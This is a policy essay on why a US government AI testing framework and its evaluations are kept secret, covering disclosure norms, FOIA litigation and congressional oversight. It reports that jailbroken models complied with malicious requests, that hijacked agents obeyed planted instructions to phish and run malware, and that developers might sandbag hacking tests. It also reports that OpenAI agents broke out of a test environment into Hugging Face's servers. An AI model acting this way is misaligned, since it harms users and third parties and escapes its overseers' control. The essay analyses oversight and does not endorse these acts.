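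CAISI's reports contained information of this kind. Its first large evaluation, in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

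In December 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and included hacking scores for American models. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5, Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 46.9 and the Kimi model scored 40. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications, Opus 4 scored slightly higher than GPT-5. A criminal could use these scores to choose a model, or even different models for different tasks.

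Premise 1 is therefore true, but its importance depends on how much attackers learn that they could not easily find elsewhere. They often learn little new about American models, because the leading companies publish safety reports with some major launches and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its own results. Chinese companies publish much less. The research firm SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for only 31 of 857 Chinese models released since 2021, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. CAISI's reports on Chinese models were therefore more likely to contain something new.

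The government kept publishing those reports after the June pause. The 94% figure describes a model that criminals can download and run, and no company can cut them off. If fear of helping attackers were the main motive for secrecy, evaluations of Chinese open models would be an obvious place to start withholding. Officials may reasonably think that warning American businesses is worth the risk, especially since an attacker with a copy of the model can repeat the test. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI is to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Officials have not explained why the benefits of publishing can outweigh the hazard for Chinese models but not for American ones.

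No attack is publicly known to have relied on a CAISI report. This is weak evidence that publishing the reports is safe, because criminals seldom reveal how they chose their tools. The models in these reports were also already available, and the Chinese ones trailed the best American models. We can't predict from this record what would happen if the government published a finding about an unreleased model with much greater hacking ability.

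The public record is also small. In May 2026 the Commerce Department said that CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The department did not say that CAISI had published them. By early June the centre and its predecessor had published at least five evaluations: the two already described, one of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and joint tests with the British institute of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude model, both listed by AISI. Three more followed by late November, all on Chinese models. If each report counts as one assessment, the five published by early June were about an eighth of the total announced in May. The true share could be higher or lower, because the department has not said what it counts as an assessment and several reports cover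 more than one model.

### Premise 2: attackers would learn before defenders could act

Computer security has dealt with this problem for decades through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the program's maker and keeps quiet while the company develops a fix. The researcher then publishes the details, either after the fix or when a deadline passes. The deadline matters because some companies used to leave reported flaws unfixed as long as nobody else knew about them.

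Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, normally gives companies 90 days to fix one before it publishes the details. If a company issues a fix by then, the team waits another 30 days to give users time to install it. When attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the company gets seven days. The CERT Coordination Center, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports for many companies, uses a default of 45 days. In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, about a week after each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire, while keeping the technical details secret until later.

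Some findings about AI models fit this system well. A developer can often block a jailbreak on a model it runs on its own servers without anyone having to install anything. Pre-release review serves partly to let developers repair flaws before launch, as Klare (2026) notes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. OpenAI and Anthropic have already worked this way with the American and British governments. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* introduces the companies' public accounts of how government testers helped them find and fix vulnerabilities.

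A finding about general hacking ability fits less well because there is no single flaw to repair. The defenders are thousands of hospitals, utilities and businesses, many of which take months to install updates. Supporters of secrecy can also argue that attackers study each security update to work out what it fixed, and that AI models make this faster. A fixed 90-day deadline might then be too short for some defenders.

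But the same facts make prolonged silence harmful. Before a model's release, only its developer, the government and the trusted partners can use it, so withholding a finding may give defenders time. After release, attackers can test the model themselves. Organisations that were not trusted partners and cannot afford their own tests then know the least.

In one case, early publication gave defenders a government assessment of a model's hacking ability before criminals could run private copies without the developer's supervision. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described that download as still to come.

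Premise 2 supports delaying disclosure until a repair, a release or a set date. Executive Order 14409 sets no such end to the delay for its findings. The premise also does not apply to the framework, because defenders have nothing to patch before the public learns how many days a review may take.

### Premise 3: published tests lose their value

Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions and answers. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on much of the internet, or on purpose, because a high score helps sell the model.

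CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 shows why a tester would want to keep some questions private. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model roughly matched American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026), which included private tests, placed it level with GPT-5, then about eight months old. V4 Pro trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, and by 34 points on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language.

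The difference does not prove contamination. The two tests involve different tasks, and V4 Pro may be worse at the second. A company can also make its model look better by choosing which scores to report. CAISI had committed to its overall set of tests in advance to rule out such selection on its own part.

The government has a particular reason to keep a hacking benchmark secret. CAISI described only two of its nine tests in that evaluation as held out and uncontaminated, and the hacking test was not one of them. Executive Order 14409 can also give developers an incentive to score low on hacking, because a high score may bring a review and delay. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them. This deliberate underperformance, which evaluators call "sandbagging", would be harder if the developer didn't know the questions.

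Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but grants another reason for classifying the benchmark: adversaries could otherwise work out which exploits the government can detect. Changing the questions every year would limit contamination, but old questions would still reveal what officials knew how to look for.

Premise 3 is the best supported of the six, but it covers little beyond the questions, the answers and some techniques. CAISI published V4 Pro's scores without releasing PortBench. It also reported that its hacking test had 285 challenges, gave the computing budget and explained the statistics behind its overall ranking. That was enough for outsiders to dispute its findings. CAISI concluded that Chinese models were about eight months behind and presented the gap as widening. *China is falling behind in the AI race*,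 published by The Decoder, countered that picture with an independent index on which the gap had stayed roughly constant.

Researchers can sometimes use a secret test without seeing it. NIST has announced a programme that will give them a "sequestered testbed", which usually means they submit a system and get back scores while the tester keeps the test data private. A similar arrangement for unclassified hacking tests would let outsiders check whether a benchmark gives consistent results, but not whether its questions are sensible.

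### Premise 4: developers share more in confidence

The reviews are voluntary, so the government depends on companies to share material that they would not show a competitor. CAISI's testing relies on developers sharing information, and its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for tests in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Companies also supply versions of their models with weakened safeguards, as The Decoder reports in *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Testers use these versions to measure what a model can do when it does not refuse, and a company would be reckless to provide one without a promise of confidentiality.

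Congress accepted similar reasoning in the 2015 statute that the government cited in October. The statute encourages companies to tell the government about cyber threats and exempts what they share from public records requests. The exemption makes sense for a company's report of an attack, and perhaps for a customer list that reveals which utilities depend on a given model. It is harder to see how it covers the framework, which is seven pages of rules written by officials. The government did not claim that the framework contained confidential business information.

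Nobody has measured how much less developers would share if the government published more. The British institute publishes results on named models and still gets access to them, which suggests that companies can tolerate some publicity. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI and other companies discussed with administration officials the importance of CAISI and of preserving its power. This is evidence that CAISI's publications had not driven OpenAI away, though it does not show that the company wanted its own results made public.

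Keeping the rules secret may even reduce participation, as some in the industry fear. A developer is more likely to hand over an unreleased model if it can read the confidentiality terms first, so premise 4 supports publishing at least those terms.

None of these reasons easily explains one of the government's earlier steps. Hindustan Times also reports that White House officials, while working on the executive order, told CAISI to remove its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement disclosed that the companies had agreed to testing, which the press had already reported, so removing it could not protect a finding, a test item or a trade secret.

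### Premise 5: the state gains from knowing first

Weeks before the executive order, Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued for giving the NSA early access to new models. Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* quotes him as saying it would be "insane" to deny the agency "the most capable hacking tools". The NSA breaks into foreign networks and helps defend American ones. With a few weeks' warning, it could search for weaknesses that a new model would expose, fix those in government systems, and use others against foreign targets. The agency had reportedly already been testing Anthropic's Mythos.

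This is a good argument for access, and it also supports some secrecy. If a foreign government learned that the NSA had a model especially good at breaking one type of equipment, it could replace that equipment. But Himes was not arguing for secret rules, and he also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, took a compatible position in a June letter to the White House. He asked officials to let the NSA and CAISI work together and, "to the extent possible", allow CAISI's research to be published (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

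The advantage is probably short-lived, and a finding that gives the NSA a lead in June may be common knowledge by autumn. Klare writes that experts soon recognised that other companies, including some in China, had abilities similar to those of Mythos or would have them before long.

Offence and defence can also conflict, so someone has to decide when the government should keep a weakness for its own use and when it should warn the people exposed to it. For years the NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and used it to collect intelligence. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The WannaCry attack, which the United States later attributed to North Korea, used the tool to spread through computers around the world, including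 those of British hospitals.

The government already has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The first Trump administration published its charter in November 2017. The charter names the participating agencies and lists what they must weigh, while decisions about individual flaws can remain classified. The administration made these rules public even though their subject matter was at least as sensitive as a hacking benchmark.

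A columnist at Semafor argues that critics of the AI framework are wrong to fear that the government is hiding something important, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He says that nobody fully understands how large language models work, that private companies know more about AI safety than the government does, and that no test can certify a model as safe. He thinks the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start, which it would want to keep private anyway. He grants that secret testing does not inspire confidence and that nobody approves medicines this way.

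He is probably right that no secret method for certifying safety exists. But testers can measure narrower things, such as whether a model can complete a particular attack, and those results are sensitive even though they are far from certifying that a model is safe. His view also weakens the case for withholding the framework. If the framework contains little of substance, publishing it would give adversaries little and show the public how limited the review is.

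### Premise 6: partial publication is not enough

A supporter of secrecy could accept most of these objections and still reply that officials cannot safely disclose some parts of the process and withhold others. An adversary might combine a threshold, a date and the name of a model to learn something that no single document contains. This happens when officials publish both a precise threshold and a list of the models above it. Agencies must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt material, but in October officials made the much broader claim that they could separate nothing from any of the 60 pages.

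It is hard to believe this of every line in the framework. Officials had described it to companies and, Semafor reported, told them of plans for a public event to promote it. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some details could help attackers but argues that targeted restrictions would be enough and that definitions such as "covered model" are safe to publish.

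The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published only part of its findings on a more dangerous subject. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT with scenarios involving an explosive device and an attack on the electrical grid. They bypassed each product's safeguards in less than 12 hours and judged the resulting plans largely viable. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the public report names the four products but withholds the prompts and methods, and it does not identify which product produced which result.

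An attacker who reads the GAO's report learns that determined users can get past the safeguards, but not how. The report came out only on 18 November, so it is too early to say whether it caused harm. It also covers only a few tests, all of products already on sale.

The best-known test of redaction comes from biology. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections but did not spread easily between people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers.

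In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding, but the journals were willing to follow it if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them. Officials never built such a system. They would have had to decide who qualified, in many countries, and prevent all those people from passing the details on. Experts convened by the World Health Organization concluded in February 2012 that this was not practical in the time available, and they favoured eventually publishing the papers in full.

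The board met again in late March to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. It said that the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse, and that knowing the specific mutations could help health authorities watch for dangerous strains in nature. Fouchier had also clarified that his virus was less deadly to ferrets infected through the air than many had believed. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who was one of the dissenters, complained that officials had designed the March meeting to produce a vote for publication.

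Supporters of secrecy can take from this that redaction is harder than it sounds. But it failed because the details that would have helped an attacker were the same ones that health authorities needed. The two kinds of detail are often easier to separate for AI models. A hospital can prepare for AI-assisted intrusions without seeing the prompt that got a model to help. They overlap when a test reveals a specific flaw in a water-treatment controller, since the plant's operator needs the same details an attacker would want. Officials would then have to warn operators privately, through channels the government already has. Publishing a timetable or a yearly total does not raise this problem.

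The dispute also led to a closed review process, which drew its own complaints. The government paused funding for some experiments of this kind in 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing proposals. The framework was public, but the department did not name the reviewers or publish their assessments. In February 2019 *Science* reported that the review panel had approved new work by Fouchier and Kawaoka without any announcement. The department said it could not release the reviews because they contained proprietary information and details of the grant competition.

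The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby objected in the *Washington Post* that the public could not find out why the government had judged the risk acceptable. They wanted to know who had approved the experiments and on what reasoning, not how to make a virus. The advisory board itself called for a more transparent review process in 2023.

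## The case for publishing the rules and the decisions

Twenty-eight advocacy groups sent President Trump a letter on 9 September 2026 asking him to publish the voluntary framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. The signers included the left-leaning Center for American Progress, as well as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually oppose regulation.

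Most of the critics accept some secrecy. The letter acknowledges that officials may have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but asks for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would publish the definitions and criteria but withhold anything that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened its lawsuit over the framework, states that the group does not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, made a similar distinction in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*, saying that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to "hide how the program works".

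The dispute is therefore mostly about the rules and the decisions. Critics give four reasons for publishing them: people should be able to read the rules that govern them, secrecy invites favouritism, outsiders could find mistakes, and the public will not trust a process it can't see. These reasons vary in strength and support publishing different things.

### Secret law

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king named Rex who fails to make law in eight ways, one of which is keeping his rules secret. Fuller thought a system that kept all its rules secret was not a legal system, because people cannot follow rules they cannot read. He admitted that few citizens ever read a statute, but publication lets the people affected criticise a rule and notice when officials ignore it. For example, a company that wants early access to a covered model and doesn't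 get it cannot argue that officials misapplied criteria it has never seen.

The Freedom of Information Act contains a version of this idea. It requires agencies to publish their general rules and policies in the Federal Register, and an agency that fails to publish a rule may not use it against anyone who lacked actual notice of it. Only the companies that White House staff briefed in August had notice of the framework. However, the protection does not cover properly classified material, and officials could argue that a voluntary framework is not a rule.

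Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. His argument applies to the legal opinions behind the framework as well as the framework itself. The earlier controversy over phone-records surveillance raised a similar issue, because the government had relied on a secret interpretation of a public statute.

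Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement, and a developer that dislikes the terms can decline them. Whether that answers the case for publication depends on what can happen to a developer that officials are unhappy with. The main evidence is the government's action against Anthropic in June.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive barring foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau administers export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. It found the restriction too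 complex to enforce and shut both models down for everyone. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model.

The government was concerned about a reported jailbreak of Fable, which it learned of from another private company. According to the Cato Institute, officials justified the controls with verbal evidence and did not produce a report from any expert evaluation. Anthropic replied that it had already tested the model with government officials, who had assured it that the model was safe. Cato opposes the policy and relays Anthropic's reply second-hand, so this account may omit evidence that officials had but did not share.

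Private talks between Anthropic and the White House ended the suspension. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for a limited set of "trusted partners". Government agencies chose these partners and have not disclosed their names or the selection criteria. The bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June. Fable came back with new safeguards that switch users to a weaker model more often. The controls lasted 18 days, or 19 counting both the first and last days, which probably explains why sources differ.

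This episode does not prove that the framework is mandatory. The directive came seven weeks before the date on the finished framework, and it relied on a separate power that the government can use against companies whether or not they volunteer for review. Cato infers that developers who refuse testing will probably face retaliation. But Anthropic says it had cooperated with testing, so the case is better evidence that cooperation does not protect a company.

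OpenAI's conduct two weeks later is stronger evidence. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government, and said the government had requested this. CEO Sam Altman called it "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives these details and argues that the export controls served as an implicit threat to every developer. OpenAI may have had other motives for complying, such as good relations with a major customer. Still, it changed its launch plans without any public order while officials were keeping a rival's models off the market.

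In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court treated a nominally voluntary scheme as censorship. A Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books had sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and the distributors stopped selling the books. The case concerned free speech and doesn't settle the status of the AI framework, but it supports judging a scheme by its practical effect.

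The secret-law argument is therefore strongest for decisions to restrict a model. A company under export controls also has unusually little recourse, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on public comment and court review. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that presidents may need the power to restrict models temporarily. It wants Congress to make that power subject to mandatory disclosure and court review, and perhaps to a congressional override.

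### When secrecy has a public justification

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. Read strictly, this would rule out many policies that most people accept, such as surprise police inspections, which would not work if the police had to announce them first.

The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson offer a more workable version in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), where they hold that a government may keep something secret if it publicly justifies the policy of keeping it secret. Thompson later argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that the decision to keep a policy secret must itself be made through an open process. For example, voters can debate whether the police should use unmarked cars without knowing which cars they are.

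The classified benchmark does reasonably well on this test. The President announced it in a published order, the reason for protecting its questions is easy to understand, and Congress can debate the arrangement. The framework does badly because officials have cited legal grounds for withholding it but have never publicly justified the secrecy.

Officials can usually give a general reason for classifying information without revealing the secret, and Executive Order 13526 already lists such reasons. A defender of the administration could still object that specific reasons sometimes reveal the secret. For example, if officials explained that they classified a threshold because it names a particular industrial controller, they would reveal the controller. A better defence may be that the public criteria for classification already provide the justification, so officials need not argue the case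 again for every document. That defence works only if officials usually apply the criteria correctly.

### How often officials classify too much

Many people who have run the system think officials often misapply the criteria. At a House hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, estimated that about half of the government's classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that about three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. In 2022 the Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, wrote to two senators that flaws in the classification system were undermining national security and democratic goals.

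Haave and Kean were giving impressions, and their figures are now 22 years old. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel has more systematic data. By 2017 it had released all or part of more than two-thirds of the documents it had reviewed since 1996. That share overstates the extent of overclassification, because people tend to appeal the decisions that look weakest, and some of the documents had become harmless with age. However, when the Justice Department's inspector general checked a sample of the department's classified documents in 2013, he did not find widespread misclassification, although he found deficiencies in how the department ran its classification programme.

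Federal agencies make so many classification decisions that careful judgement is difficult. In 2017 they reported almost 50 million decisions to mark material as classified because it reused already classified information. The office that collected these totals later stopped publishing them because it doubted their accuracy.

This evidence shows that a classification marking is weak proof that disclosure would be dangerous. None of it concerns AI testing, and it cannot show that officials have misclassified the framework. Someone outside the agency has to read a document to check its marking, and a judge could do that for the framework.

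### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The case began on 7 August, when Protect Democracy filed its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) with the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and similar requests with the Treasury and two White House offices. It asked for six categories of records on the framework and on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which the government and companies share information about software vulnerabilities. It also asked the agencies to process the requests quickly, because companies release new frontier models every few weeks or months.

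On 17 August the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Office of Science and Technology Policy asked Protect Democracy to send its request by other means. The Treasury and the export-control bureau had not answered the request for faster handling by 1 September, when the group sued all four and sought a preliminary injunction.

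The Office of Science and Technology Policy responded quickly to the lawsuit, releasing 132 pages by 15 September, but they were almost entirely blacked out. As Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the pages revealed almost nothing except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

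The two sides also reached an agreement in September. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms that companies accept when they join GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* pointed out that it did so despite the September agreement.

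Officials cited classification and the 2015 cybersecurity statute to withhold nearly all the records. They also cited internal deliberation for the framework and business confidentiality for the messages about trusted partners. According to Bot Mutiny, the index that accompanied the refusal lists the earliest message identifying trusted partners under 25 June and the framework under 31 July. Officials were thus deciding who could use a covered model at least five weeks before they had finished the rules. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The only record the government identified on its legal authority is a draft executive order from 24 May, which includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Officials withheld the draft under the exemption for internal deliberation.

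The government has a good chance of keeping that draft secret. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington let the Justice Department withhold an opinion that the Office of Legal Counsel had written for the FBI, because the FBI had not adopted it as policy. The October letter claims a privilege for presidential communications, but Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request for the framework, argued in The Daily Signal that the National Cyber Director's office and the other agencies have no executive privilege.

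Whether the framework itself is released may depend on the classification claim. Protect Democracy had assumed that the framework was unclassified, partly because of an official's remark to Axios in August. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and with a senior official directly involved. A judge can ask when and how officials classified the framework, and can read it in private before ruling.

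Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November. Such cases can take years. Cato Institute's *Why Is President Trump’s DOJ Protecting Biden’s CBDC Plan?* (2026) describes a November 2022 request for the Justice Department's analysis of whether a digital dollar would need new legislation. The department refused in 2025, citing internal deliberation and legal advice. Cato sued, and the case ended in dismissal. If the AI case takes as long, companies will release many more models before the public can read the framework.

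### Favouritism and smaller developers

A secret rule gives an advantage to anyone who has read it. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* argues that review is a burden, and that a company that knows the requirements can plan for them while others guess. According to Fortune, the briefed companies learned, for example, that they should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. A developer that had not heard this might submit an early version and lose weeks.

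The framework reportedly excludes open models, and the companies that make them are unsure whether they could submit one voluntarily. But exclusion spares these companies the delay of government review and could help them catch up with the leaders. It is too early to know whether they gain or lose overall, which depends on how much customers care about the review.

Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) raised the interests of customers in an August letter to the administration and argued that clear standards would strengthen national security by preserving the incentive to build and use trusted American models. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

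Early access to models creates a second opportunity for favouritism. The Center for American Progress points out that the administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude its Democratic counterpart. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that either has happened. Choosing partners from a developer's customer list would limit officials' options somewhat, but they could still favour some customers for political reasons.

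The government has a serious reason not to publish the names of trusted partners. Foreign intelligence services would learn which organisations already had a powerful model that was not yet on the market, and some of those organisations might be easier to break into than the developer. This justifies withholding the names during early access, but not the criteria for choosing partners, and the reason becomes much weaker once anyone can buy access.

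Publishing the rules would not be enough to expose favouritism, because officials can apply a neutral rule unevenly. In June, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, while OpenAI kept a limited release and reached a general launch in about two weeks. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had been trying to designate a "supply chain risk". Politics could explain the difference in treatment, but so could a worse jailbreak or a more capable model. To tell which, someone would need the findings and the reasons for both decisions.

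### Tests that outsiders cannot check

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objects that the public cannot scrutinise the quality or relevance of the government's benchmarks. Her objection goes further than those of most other critics because it concerns the tests themselves.

Outside researchers have found errors in tests that experts relied on. MMLU was for several years a standard test of a model's general knowledge. Because they could read its questions, Aryo Gema and colleagues were able to recheck a sample of them for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). They estimated that about 6.5% of the questions on the whole test contained errors, such as a wrong answer in the key. Of the virology questions they examined, 57% had a problem. A biosecurity official who had relied on those questions could have badly misjudged a model.

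A closer parallel is the Clipper chip, which the government proposed in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators with legal authority decode them. The NSA had designed the cipher and classified it. Five outside cryptographers were given access and reported that they saw no significant risk of anyone finding a shortcut to break it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at Bell Labs, experimented with a device based on the same system and found a flaw outside the cipher, which was the part the five had studied. A user could disable the government's access by trying values until the device accepted a false one, which took less than an hour on average.

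The administration could instead argue from this case that cleared experts can review a secret system without publication. Such experts were able to examine the cipher, and the cipher itself held up. The government could likewise ask a cleared panel to review its hacking benchmark, which would keep the test questions secret. Developers provide another check, since a company that sees its own results can complain about a faulty test.

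However, developers' complaints will be one-sided. A company has every reason to challenge a test that makes its model look dangerous, but little reason to report one that makes the model look safer than it is. Some developers may not learn enough to complain, since Hickok notes that staff without security clearances might never see how their model scored. Participants are therefore least likely to correct the more serious mistake, overstating a model's safety, and a cleared panel would need instructions to look for it.

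Publishing the general scope of the tests would help other evaluators without revealing any test questions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. On the same day, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, based on roughly 1,300 records of the agents' activity. Protect Democracy points out in its complaint that other evaluators still cannot tell whether the government's review covers this kind of failure. A one-sentence answer would let them see where more testing is needed and would be of little use to an attacker.

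### Trust

Cato argues that the main purpose of a government evaluation is to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims, which a secret evaluation cannot do. Many Americans already doubt federal AI policy. In a poll that CBS News cited in September, nearly two-thirds of respondents said it will probably not make sure people use AI appropriately. The poll doesn't show that secrecy caused the doubt, which may instead come from dislike of AI or the administration.

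Publication might not help much. In a 2013 experiment in the Netherlands and South Korea, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues found that transparency had a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust in government. People who see how officials make decisions may be disappointed. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that the aim should be to help people trust what is trustworthy, and that releasing more information does not automatically do this.

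Given O'Neill's point, the trust argument should aim for trust that the process deserves. For that, people need evidence that someone competent and independent has checked the process. A reassuring press release could make the public feel safer without such evidence. The trust argument therefore depends largely on the earlier arguments about favouritism and error.

In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Rocco reported that Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared AI review with banking. Carson said that outside auditors know how bank regulators define a violation, and customers know that their bank has to meet strong standards. The comparison supports publishing the rules, but it also supports some secrecy. American bank examiners keep the rating they give each bank confidential, partly because a bad rating could start a run on the bank.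 Customers accept this secrecy partly because the government insures their deposits, but no comparable insurance protects a hospital from an AI-assisted attack.

Banking also shows how secret findings can hide a regulator's mistakes. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision and published confidential material about the bank the following month. The review found that supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Depositors could not have learned this from the banking rules, which were already public.

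## What Congress may see, and what full access could mean

On the public's behalf, Congress could check the voluntary framework, the test results and the decisions. Its committees have a strong legal claim to see all three, but enforcing that claim is slow. A member who asks alone is in a much weaker legal position. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) covers most of the law in this section.

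### The power to investigate

The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that the power to legislate includes the power to investigate, because lawmakers cannot write sensible laws without information about the subject. An investigation must have a legislative purpose, which courts interpret broadly. A committee does not need a pending bill, and it may examine how an agency spends its money or carries out existing law. An investigation into the testing of frontier models would easily meet this requirement.

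Each chamber delegates its power to compel evidence to committees, which can use it only on subjects within their jurisdiction. Several could claim jurisdiction over AI testing. The Senate commerce committee and the House science committee oversee NIST, and therefore the centre that used to be CAISI. The homeland security committees oversee CISA. The NSA answers to the armed services committees as part of the Pentagon and to the intelligence committees as a spy agency. This overlap gives Congress several committees through which to seek evidence, but it also lets officials tell one committee that its question belongs to another.

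Presidents have claimed a right to withhold information from Congress for almost as long as Congress has existed. In 1792 the House investigated the army's defeat under General Arthur St. Clair and asked for the administration's papers. George Washington and his cabinet concluded that a president should release whatever papers the public good permitted and refuse those whose disclosure would harm the public, and Washington then cooperated. Congress can cite the episode as a precedent for cooperation by default, but presidents can also cite it to justify exceptions.

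### Clearances and the need to know

Members of Congress don't need clearances to read classified documents, because the executive presumes that elected officeholders are trustworthy. If a president could deny them clearances, he could choose his own overseers. But the exemption also means that nobody vets them. After the January 2021 riot at the Capitol, Roll Call's *When it comes to security clearances, rules for others don't apply* (2021) reported that some people doubted whether certain members, including Republican leaders of defence and intelligence panels, would meet the minimum standards. House members, but not senators, must swear not to disclose classified information except as the House allows.

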